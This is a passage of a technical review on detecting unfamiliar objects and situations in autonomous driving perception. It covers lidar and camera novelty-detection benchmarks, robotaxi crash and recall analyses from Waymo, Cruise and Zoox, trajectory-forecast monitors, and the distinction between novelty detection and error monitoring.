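A newer lidar benchmark, Spotting the Unexpected (STU), does count false alarms. Its 72 driving sequences contain hazards from real traffic as well as buckets, chairs and surfboards that the researchers placed. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an ordinary lidar network labelling an armchair on the road as "road", and therefore as free space.

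Their own method makes artificial obstacles by selecting a patch of road in a lidar scan, raising part of it into a smooth random bump and labelling the bump unknown. The network trains on these bumps and, more cautiously, on unlabelled points in the recordings. Points on roads and buildings vastly outnumber points on bicycles, so a bicycle can get a high novelty score just because it is rare. To correct for this, another component learns the usual pattern of class scores and adjusts the novelty score to it. DBSCAN then groups the flagged points into objects.

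Measured over individual points, the results on the test sequences are excellent, with an AUROC of 99.3% and an FPR95 of 3.3%. Even so, in a scan with 100,000 known points, 3.3% would be 3,300 false alarms. The results for whole objects are much weaker. STU reports both recall and recognition quality, the score used in WayPOP, and together they reveal the number of false finds. For every 100 unknown objects,

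false finds = 2 × found / recognition quality − found − 100

| Method | Recognition quality | Found, of 100 unknown objects | False finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 2.1% | 26 | about 2,330 |
| Classifier trained on unlabelled points | 8.2% | 18 | about 310 |
| Ensemble of networks | 10.4% | 17 | about 200 |
| Li and colleagues | 31.3% | 26 | about 38 |

The new method found no more objects than the maximum logit method, but it made about 98% fewer false detections. That is real progress, because a car could not use a detector that makes 90 false detections for every correct one. The new method still missed three in four objects and made three false detections for every two correct ones.

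Some of the misses may be less serious than they look. Li and colleagues point out that their network outlines unknown objects imprecisely because it has no real ones to learn boundaries from. As in WayPOP, an outline that overlaps the labelled object too little counts as a miss even if a planner could use it.

The method found 50.5% of the unknown objects in the validation sequences, twice the share it found in the test sequences. The maximum logit scored about the same in both, so harder test scenes probably don't fully explain the gap. The researchers may have fitted their design choices too closely to the validation scenes.

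### Teaching a camera detector what an object is

Camera detectors commonly estimate objectness, the chance that a region contains any object, from how well a box fits a labelled object. This works against unfamiliar things, because a detector tends to draw poor boxes around them. Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, replaced the measure with occupancy:

occupancy = area of the box covered by labelled objects / area of the box

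Suppose a box straddles two parked cars, each the same size as the box, with 45% of the box on each car. Its overlap with either car is 0.45/1.55, or 0.29, so a score based on fit would be low. But its occupancy is 90%, because the two cars together cover that much of it. The detector therefore learns to respond to the contents of a box even when the edges are wrong.

The researchers trained the detector on a mix of street images and everyday photographs, and put every object outside the driving classes into an "unknown" class. In use, the detector also keeps boxes with a low class score if their occupancy is high enough, and labels them "unknown".

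The table compares UNCOVER with YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, two detectors that search for objects by written name. It shows the share of unknown objects each detector found with its 100 strongest "unknown" boxes per image, and its false-positive rate on the road surface. The Fishyscapes objects are real obstacles from the *Lost and Found* recordings. The Cityscapes objects include rubbish bins, pushchairs and trailers, often small and partly hidden.

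| Detector | Fishyscapes: found | Fishyscapes: false positives | Cityscapes: found | Cityscapes: false positives | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCOVER | 58.6% | 1.1% | 15.7% | 0.6% | 26 |
| YOLO-World | 33.7% | 6.1% | 12.2% | 0.9% | 31 |
| Grounding DINO | 74.0% | 0.9% | 30.5% | 0.3% | 6 |

Without occupancy, UNCOVER's recall on Cityscapes fell to 8.4% and its false-positive rate rose to 2.1%. Many of the false alarms that remained with occupancy came from shadows and road markings, which look distinct but have no height. A filter that checks whether each box has the depth pattern of an object standing up from the road lowered the false-positive rate on Fishyscapes to 0.8% without losing any obstacles. A much stricter setting lowered the rate to 0.1% but reduced recall to 36.5%. Such a filter also doesn't help with potholes, which are dangerous but don't rise above the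 road.

*Beyond Known Objects* takes objectness from a detector that already exists. It uses the activations in the detector's last hidden layer, which are the numbers its units produce for each box:

negative-aware norm = sum of the activations' sizes / number of active units

Activations of 3, 0, 0 and 1 have a norm of 4/2 = 2, while 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a norm of 4/4 = 1, so a few strong activations score higher than many weak ones. A small classifier combines this norm with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box. Training the classifier took about a minute on roughly 400 images, compared with 140 hours or more for competing methods.

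On a thoroughly labelled set of everyday photographs, this method found 39.2% of unknown objects, averaged over increasingly strict overlap requirements. It gave unknown objects a known label 308 times, compared with 881 for the next best method. Recall without the norm was 37.4%, so the norm added only 1.8 percentage points. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for its "unknown" boxes and shows driving scenes only as example pictures.

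### Does objectness carry over to the street?

Results for another detector, PROB, suggest that good scores on everyday photographs may not carry over to other settings. PROB also learns objectness from known classes, and three research groups have tested it in different settings. In *Exploring Open World Object Detection on Autonomous Driving Image Data*, Olsson and Johansson (2024) trained it on street images from the Zenseact dataset, with cars, vans, pedestrians and bicycles as the known classes.

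| Training images | Known classes | Test images | Unknown objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 20 | Everyday photographs | 19.4% |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 80 | Everyday photographs, more fully labelled | 37.6% |
| Street images (Zenseact) | 4 | Street images | 4.0% |
| Street images (Cityscapes) | 8 | Obstacles from Fishyscapes | 4.4% |

The rows differ in their scoring rules and in many other ways, but both street results are very low. A detector trained on four kinds of road user may recognise only a narrow range of things as objects. But the Zenseact unknowns included ordinary vehicles such as trucks, trams and motorcycles, and PROB may have labelled some of the trucks "van" instead of missing them.

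Small objects and small training sets are other likely causes of the low scores. Olsson and Johansson trained the first stage on fewer than 4,000 images. In their validation images, PROB found only 1 of 104 objects that covered fewer than 100 pixels, but 87% of those that covered more than 10,000. Schmarje and colleagues, whose Cityscapes result is in the last row, also suspect that PROB needs more training data than Cityscapes provides. UNCOVER found 58.6% of the same obstacles after training on Cityscapes plus varied photographs, so low scores are not inevitable for street scenes.

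### Using names to find things without a class

Grounding DINO found the most unknown objects in the UNCOVER comparison and made few false alarms, but it was searching partly for objects named in advance. The researchers gave it a list of about 50 names, including rubbish bins, wheelchairs, animals, pallets and electric scooters. Some came from asking a language model for objects likely to appear on roads, and others from Cityscapes' own description of the objects in the test. Most open-vocabulary models in WayPOP did badly when they had only general phrases.

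It was also slow, processing only 6 images per second. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres while the detector processes one image, compared with 0.5 metres for UNCOVER. A couple of metres may not matter, but the car would travel about 7 metres if the system waited for three consistent detections. These processing speeds were measured on older graphics processors, so newer hardware would reduce the delay.

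Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, avoid the delay by preparing the text in advance. Their method needs only the names of the known classes:

1. An existing lidar detector draws a box around an object. The software collects the detector's features for that object and adds the size and position of the box and some information about the whole scene.
2. A small network converts these features into the format used by CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. It learns to place a pedestrian's features close to CLIP's representation of "This object is a pedestrian".
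3. In use, the software compares each object with the stored sentence for every known class. It multiplies the highest similarity by the strength of the object's features, and flags the object as unknown if the result is too low.

Suppose a car's features have a strength of 10 and a similarity of 0.9 to the sentence for "car", which gives a score of 9. A shopping trolley might have a strength of 6 and a highest similarity of 0.7, for a score of 4.2. With a threshold of 6, the system would accept the car and flag the trolley.

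The researchers tested the method on nine classes they had kept out of training. They set the threshold to accept 95% of known objects, so the false-alarm rate was 5%. The table shows the share of unknown objects that still passed as known, for two versions of the same detector.

| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Training on shrunken and enlarged known objects | 37.0% | 66.7% |
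| ALOOD | 37.3% | 38.8% |

ALOOD's main advantage is that it performs consistently across the two detectors. The method that trains on resized objects did slightly better than ALOOD with one detector but far worse with the other. ALOOD flagged only about 7 more of every 100 unknown objects than plain softmax confidence did. If known objects outnumbered unknown ones 100 to 1, ALOOD would still raise about eight false alarms for each correct alarm.

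Like other scores applied after detection, it also cannot flag a trolley that the lidar detector dismissed as background.

### Describing a hazard in words

A vision-language model that can describe a picture might explain what an unfamiliar object is and why it is dangerous. *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) sets up a competition to test this on more than 200 dashcam videos. The hazards range from wild animals and plastic bags to ordinary cars and pedestrians. Entrants' software has to detect when the driver reacts, identify the hazard and name it.

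The organisers supply a box around every relevant object, so the competition doesn't test whether software can find objects, which is where most of the detectors above failed. To discourage guessing, they divide the number of correctly chosen hazards by the number of real hazards or the number of guesses, whichever is larger. Software that picks three objects when only a kangaroo is dangerous gets at most a third of the credit.

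Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, describe the entry that came second out of 32. One part of it classifies each boxed object and treats anything outside a list of normal traffic, such as cars and trucks, as a possible hazard. This part still uses a class list, but as a list of things to ignore, so it could miss a hazard that is a car. The vision-language model MOLMO then names the chosen object. The entry reduced the error of the organisers' example program by a third, but that program only picked the object nearest the centre of the image.

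The naming score is a poor measure of whether the model invents objects, because it checks only whether the right name appears somewhere in the description. When Picek and colleagues prompted MOLMO for a short caption of one scene, the output was "Large bush obstructs road ahead." When they prompted it for the five most likely labels, the output was vehicle, bush, animal, obstacle and hazard. Under the scoring rule, that second output would be right for a bush, a vehicle or an animal, even though a car could not use it to predict whether the object might move.

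Every video also contains a hazard, so a program could report one on every drive without penalty. The competition therefore cannot measure how often a program would raise an alarm on a road without hazards.

The follow-up competition, 2COOOL, was designed to be more demanding. AlShami and colleagues planned to use about 700 videos, including some without any incident, for which the software should write no report. Human judges would check the best entries for accuracy, which could expose invented details. Their outline was published before the competition, so it contains no scores.

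The organisers of 2COOOL wanted software that searches recorded drives and reports rare events, so that engineers can improve the design and training of their systems. A delay of a few seconds does not matter for that use, and a person can check the report. If such software had to trigger emergency braking, a car at 50 km/h would travel 14 metres for each second spent composing a description.

### A bag, a stone and a cloud of steam

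Even a perfect class-free detector would not give the planner enough information to choose a response. An object 40 centimetres wide in the lane could be a plastic bag, in which case the car should drive on, or a stone, which it should brake for or steer around. Steam from a manhole can also reflect laser pulses and appear in lidar data as an obstacle, although a car can drive through it.

A single "unknown" class hides the differences between the objects in it. Schmarje and colleagues prompted Grounding DINO with names that included puddles and manhole covers as well as dogs and pallets, and counted them all as the same class. Higher recall on such a class could therefore mean more unnecessary braking. Sensors can measure some properties of an unidentified object. Part of a laser pulse often passes through steam to the surface behind it, and radar mostly passes through too. A bag may shift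 in the wind, but one caught on the road surface can look as still and solid as a stone.

Geometry is much more useful for predicting where a moving object will go than whether a stationary one will start to move. A track gives a moving object's speed and direction whatever its label, which could have helped in Tempe. A child and a litter bin at the kerb both have a speed of zero, but only the child might run into the road.

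Without a class, the planner has to make the same assumption about both. Uber's software treated unknown objects as stationary. A cautious planner could assume that any of them might start moving. An object that accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 4 metres in two seconds, enough to get from the kerb into the car's path, so the car would have to slow down for every bin, post and bush close to the road.

Schmarje and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, consider a wrong label less serious than a missed object. This view is most convincing when the object is large, solid and already in the lane, because a car should avoid an armchair or a stack of pallets however it labels them.

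## The Waymo towed truck and the Cruise dragging: familiar things in unfamiliar arrangements

A car can detect an object, label it correctly and still hit it if the software predicts the wrong path. On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. Ten weeks earlier, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had run over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Pickups and pedestrians are common on American streets, so a novelty detector that checks each object separately may not flag them.

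### A pickup that faced one way and moved the other

Waymo described the collisions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while improperly driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle pointed to one side, so the pickup stuck out at a steady angle into the lane to the right.

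A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. Both impacts were at low relative speed, neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

According to the recall report, Waymo's software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. The software had therefore detected the pickup and was predicting its path. Neither document describes the prediction or mentions any alarm about an unfamiliar situation.

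The forecaster may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was pointing, as vehicles nearly always do. A vehicle angled at 20° to the road and travelling at 10 m/s would shift sideways by 3.4 metres every second, about the width of a lane, so the software could have predicted that the lane would be clear by the time the car arrived. It may instead have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line, as a trailer does after a turn. Either forecast would have conflicted with the pickup's recent track, because the pickup kept moving straight along the road with its body at the same angle.

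Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024. It did not explain how the fix works. The new software might specifically recognise badly towed vehicles, or it might rely more on observed motion, which would also help with many other unfamiliar arrangements.

Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, and by February 2024 its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver. But the second collision shows how a rare error can recur, since cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same truck.

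### Why a score for each object can stay silent

Pickups that face south are common, and so are pickups that move north. A pickup that faces south while moving north is rare, but a novelty score computed from a single picture cannot reflect this, because the picture shows which way the truck faces but not which way it is moving.

If 45% of pickups face south and 55% move north, treating the two facts as unrelated would suggest that about 25% do both, when the true share might be one in a hundred thousand. A system has to model the two facts together to detect that the combination is strange.

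The pickup's angle to the road was also ordinary in any single image, because every vehicle is at an angle for a second or two when it turns or changes lanes. The angle was unusual only because it persisted, so a score would have to cover several seconds to detect it. The score might also have to include the tow truck and be based on a learned model of how towing and towed vehicles normally line up.

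### What the Cruise car detected before the impact

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyze the San Francisco crash and published the analysis (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined it with a law firm's report on Cruise's response to produce a clearer timeline.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's.

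| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 38.3 before | The software starts tracking her as a pedestrian |
| 4.8 before | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan point to a possible collision |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 2.0 before | The software first loses track of her |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
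| 0.3 before | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| 0.25 before | The car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | The car stops |
| 1.83 after | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 after | The software detects a problem with the wheels and orders a stop |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good |

Until the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software tracked and labelled both correctly and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But the planner only checked whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's own, and found no conflict. The danger came from the positions of the pedestrian and the Nissan relative to each other. A novelty score for each object would probably have been low, since one was a pedestrian in a crosswalk and the other a car in its lane.

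The Nissan then carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds before she fell. Within a second of the first impact, the Cruise software was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. A novelty score might have risen at this point, because few training images probably show someone tumbling over a car, but the software kept losing track of the person it would have been scoring.

The car eventually braked because the software detected that the space ahead was occupied, without identifying the object. This class-free detection can make a car stop for a pallet, but here it came so late that the car slowed by only half a mile per hour before the impact.

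Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. Yet Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that braking deadline. Koopman concludes that the car had time to stop, and argues that a car should not ignore a collision with a pedestrian in the next lane. Exponent may still be right that a human driver would probably not have reacted in time.

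### How a side-impact label led to the dragging

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based partly on the kind of object involved, the location of the impact and the estimated severity. It sorted objects into only two groups. The first contained motor vehicles and other large objects. The second contained vulnerable road users (people outside vehicles), small objects and anything unclassified.

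This was a more cautious rule for unknown objects than Uber's rule for "other" in Tempe. Exponent concluded that the unstable classification of the pedestrian did not affect what the car did after hitting her, because the software would have treated her as a vulnerable road user with or without a label. The errors that led to the dragging concerned her position and the map:

1. To locate the impact, the software used the positions of tracked objects just before it. The lidar sensors that supplied these positions had almost no view of the pedestrian, apart from one raised leg bent out towards the next lane.
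2. Without consistent detections, the software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
3. It rated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. The software therefore rejected the spot where the car had stopped and drove on.

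The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. It then dragged her roughly 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph.

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side of the Cruise car from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but neither classified nor tracked them. The published analysis, from which Cruise left out confidential business information, does not fully explain this failure. Training images usually show most of a person's body, so the software may not have recognized a pair of legs beside a wheel as a pedestrian. The detections may also have been too brief for the software to track her legs.

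The dragging ended because of a check that compares how far the car's wheels turn and needs no information about pedestrians. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. When the difference grew large enough, the software treated it as a malfunction and ordered a stop. Exponent calls this stop immediate, though it took three seconds. Koopman says the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

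Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. It added that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and stated that its update would have kept the car stationary. According to the report, the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Cruise estimated that cars with the old software might have had a similar crash that risked serious injury about once every 10 million to 100 million miles, as reported in Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased operations by the time the regulator closed its inquiry, so the update never had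 a long trial on the road.

### A fallen e-scooter rider beside a stopped car

Zoox, another robotaxi company, had a similar problem in 2025. On 8 May, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell right next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles because of a defect that depended on a person's position. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a vehicle that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could set off "without continuing to detect" a person lying at certain places immediately beside it. The report does not explain whether the sensors had a blind spot there or the software failed to recognise someone lying down. Only the second would be a failure to handle an unfamiliar appearance.

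In both cases, keeping the person in memory might have helped more than a novelty score. Koopman argues that a car should not "forget" a pedestrian whom another vehicle has just hit a few feet away. A car could stay stopped until it has located that person, even if no sensor currently detects anyone.

### Checking forecasts against what happens

A monitor can also look for unfamiliar motion by comparing each forecast with what the object then does. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue for this approach because planners act on forecasts, and a check on individual frames can miss a bad one.

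Their method builds on CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a standard technique for detecting when a process has changed. A simple version keeps a running total of unusually large errors:

new total = max(0, old total + forecast error − allowance)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the software forecasts each object's position half a second ahead and checks one forecast every half second. The allowance is 0.6 metres, and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 2 metres.

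| Check | Forecast error | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 m | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 m | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 m | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 m | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.5 m | 1.8 |
| 7 | 1.3 m | 2.5 (alarm) |

The effect of the single large error at the second check fades, but three large errors in a row trigger the alarm. A truck that keeps moving differently from its forecast would produce such a run. In this example, the alarm would come 1.5 seconds after the first bad forecast, which might have been soon enough in Phoenix, where the cars were approaching the pickup slowly.

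A fixed allowance works badly if errors are normally larger in some places than others. At a busy junction where errors of 1 metre are normal, the total above would grow by 0.4 at each check and cause a false alarm after three seconds. Guo and Su found that forecast errors in real driving data often have distinct low and high modes, which change with the driving context. Their version, Mode-Aware CUSUM, identifies the current mode and adjusts its thresholds to match. It consistently reduced detection delay and false alarms on large sets of recorded trajectories.

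*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) addresses forecasts that become highly inaccurate while still looking physically plausible, with no rise in the forecaster's reported uncertainty. The method models normal errors with a hidden Markov model, in which traffic switches between unobserved states, each with its own typical errors. It then measures how far the distribution of recent errors has moved from normal. Engineers do not need to know in advance what errors an unfamiliar situation will produce.

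The method reduced detection delay on three real-world driving datasets and has mathematical guarantees on delay and false alarms. Such guarantees usually apply to averages and assume the model of normal errors is correct, so they do not ensure that a car will detect a particular towed truck in time. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) instead detects shifts using gradients, which describe how a forecaster's parameters would need to change to reduce its error on an example.

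The simple monitor above might have reacted to the first collision in San Francisco. The Nissan could carry the pedestrian almost 5 metres in half a second, while at her estimated walking speed of 2.6 mph she would have moved about 0.6 metres. An error of around 4 metres would trigger the alarm at once, with more than a second left before the last chance to brake. The software first lost track of her about 0.9 seconds after the Nissan hit her, so there may have been time for the check. Once she was under the Cruise car, the software had no track of her, so there was no forecast to check.

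Any such monitor has to wait for a forecast to fail, and waiting is more dangerous at higher speeds. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the underlying problem. When another vehicle edges out of a driveway and stops, the robotaxi makes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that it will keep coming. Zoox found that this happened only above 40 mph. At that speed, a car covers 27 metres during the 1.5-second delay in the example. Cars often creep out of driveways, so a forecast can be confidently wrong even in a familiar arrangement.

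### Unfamiliar scenes

Some failures involve more than the movement of one or two objects. In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene that had no cones around it and was hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox had experienced no other event of this kind. Scoring each detected object would help little there, because smoke can prevent the detector from finding the objects.

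NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) warns that Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Traffic cones and people directing traffic are familiar, but their meaning depends on where they stand and what they are doing. The recalls do not establish that these scenes were missing from Waymo's training data.

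Engineers can apply open-set recognition to whole scenes. A classifier learns types of traffic situation, such as a lane change or a queue at a junction, and rejects a situation that fits none of them. But the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of objects. With 20 known classes and ten possible positions for each additional object, there are about 2,000 arrangements of two objects and 150,000 of three. A busy street contains dozens of objects, so almost every scene is new in some way, and most are harmless. A useful scene monitor would have to learn which relationships matter, such as the difference between the direction a vehicle faces and the direction it moves, or the distance between a fallen person and the car's wheels.

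## Turning a novelty alarm into a driving decision

A monitor that flagged every unusual street scene would raise alarms almost constantly, and braking hard for each one would be dangerous. The car's response should depend on how likely the alarm is to be right and how much harm each possible response could do if it is the wrong one.

### Why most alarms are false

Consider an invented runtime monitor that checks every object the car tracks. It flags 95% of unknown objects and wrongly flags 1% of known ones, which is much better than most of the methods tested on street scenes. Suppose that one tracked object in 10,000 is unknown. For every million objects, the monitor then gives these results:

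| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Known objects | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. Catching every unknown object would raise that share only to 0.99%, because the false alarms come from the known objects. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 known objects.

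Real detectors produce many false alarms even where unknown objects are common. Ilyas and colleagues trained a detector on street images to which they had added artificial unknown objects. On the *Lost and Found* recordings, it found 1,245 unknown objects, missed 683 and made 2,565 false detections, so about a third of its alarms were real. On an ordinary drive, without staged obstacles, the share of real alarms would be far lower.

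### What waiting for more frames gains and costs

Suppose the monitor checks every camera frame, at ten frames a second, and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames. An hour of driving has 36,000 frames, so the monitor raises 360 false alarms, or one every ten seconds.

One remedy is to respond only after several flagged frames in a row. How much this helps depends on whether errors in successive frames are related. In the table, "unrelated" means each ordinary frame has an independent 1% chance of a false flag. "Persistent" means 1% of ordinary frames still get a false flag, but each false flag has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. An unbroken run of flags counts as one alarm.

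| Flagged frames required | False alarms per hour, unrelated errors | False alarms per hour, persistent errors | Minimum added delay | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 360 | 36 | none | none |
| 2 | 3.6 | 32 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| 3 | 0.04 | 29 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| 10 | practically none | 14 | 0.9 s | 12.5 m |

Requiring an alarm in three frames reduces false alarms to one every 28 hours if errors in different frames are unrelated, but it removes only about a fifth of them if errors persist from frame to frame. Real errors are likely to persist, because a snow-covered car that looks strange now will look almost the same a tenth of a second later.

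The same difference affects how much the car can learn about a single object. Before any alarm, the odds that the object is unknown are 1 to 9,999. If errors are unrelated, each flagged frame multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.01, or 95. The probability that the object is unknown rises to 0.94% after one flag, 47% after two and 98.8% after three. If false flags persist as in the table, each flag after the first multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.9, and the probability after three flags is about 1%.

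The delay is longest for the unknown objects that are hardest to recognise. Suppose the monitor flags an e-scooter rider in only half the frames, at random. It takes two frames on average to produce one flag, but 14 to produce three in a row. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 17 metres in the extra 1.2 seconds. Requiring three flags within any five frames would be faster, but it would cause about six times as many false alarms as requiring three in a row if errors are independent between frames.

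A second check that fails for different reasons than the first can add more information than another frame. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a camera model's output with lidar points or with a second camera's view. If such a check had the same error rates as the invented monitor and its errors were unrelated, an alarm from both would raise the probability from 0.94% to 47% without waiting for another frame. But in heavy spray or fog, both could fail together.

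Other monitors in the survey check for inconsistency, such as an object that keeps appearing and disappearing or a label that keeps changing. Such a monitor could have reacted to the changing labels in Tempe.

### Novelty and error are different targets

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that runtime monitors should aim to catch a model's errors, whether or not the input is novel. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs for which it gives the correct answer:

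scope of f = {x : f(x) = correct answer for x}

A perfect novelty detector would reject every input that differs from the training data, while a perfect error monitor would reject every input the model gets wrong. The novelty detector can therefore reject an unfamiliar input that the model handles correctly, or accept a familiar one that the model gets wrong.

A model can be right about an unfamiliar input. In one example, a classifier of animals and vehicles correctly identified 93.7% of ordinary images and 80.4% of images made twice as bright. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. A novelty detector would also miss errors that the model makes on familiar inputs.

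A model can be right about an unfamiliar input only if the input belongs to a known class and just looks different, because every available label is wrong for a new class. But some errors hardly matter for driving. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of mistaking a tree for a street lamp.

To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector by supplying the correct label, familiar or unfamiliar, for every image. They tested it on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, each with two networks. A third of the combinations used unknown classes, a third used altered images, such as blurred ones, and a third used adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network.

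In the tests with unknown classes, the perfect detector raised no false alarms, but in most of these tests it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. It missed an even larger share in the tests with altered images and attacks.

These shares depend on the mix of familiar and unknown images. The classifier above would mislabel 630 of 10,000 familiar images. Adding 10,000 images of unknown classes would add 10,000 errors, and the perfect novelty detector would catch 94% of the total. If only one image in 10,000 were of an unknown class, the same detector would catch about one error in 631. At that rate, even if the classifier labeled 99.9% of familiar images correctly, the detector would catch only about one error in eleven.

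A car with perfect novelty detection could still make most of its perception errors without warning. Novelty detection is useful nonetheless, because an unknown object may be much more dangerous than an ordinary mistake.

Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the target is catching errors or detecting novelty. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features fall within ranges recorded during training. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting novelty. Excluding misclassified training images when recording the ranges raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that flagged actual errors stayed at 68%. For the other five monitors, they used the threshold that worked best on the test data, so those results are probably better than would be achievable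 in practice.

### Later work combines the two

Later papers partly accept this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for novelty detection were generally worse at detecting errors.

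Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose using separate scores for how familiar an input seems and how reliable its predicted label seems. The system accepts a prediction only if each score passes its own threshold. In one of their comparisons, a training technique called CutMix improved a classifier's novelty detection but made its confidence a worse indicator of its own errors. Testing only novelty detection would not have revealed the second effect.

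Using two scores helped noticeably with far novelty but very little with near novelty. The comparison also favours two scores because the researchers search for the best pair of thresholds on the test data. A pair can always do at least as well as one threshold, since the system can ignore the second.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, treat novelty and error monitors as complementary in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). They tested three monitors on a model that locates runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits the system was designed for, the second checks whether image properties such as brightness are unusual, and the third checks the model's internal values for signs of an error.

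The model was wrong about 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The table follows from the published results.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Correct predictions rejected, as a share of all images | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 15.9% | 20.5% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| Internal values | 20% | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

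Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so catching nearly half is only a small improvement. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than chance. The position monitor is not meant to predict errors, so this comparison is somewhat unfair, but its rejections still make the system unavailable.

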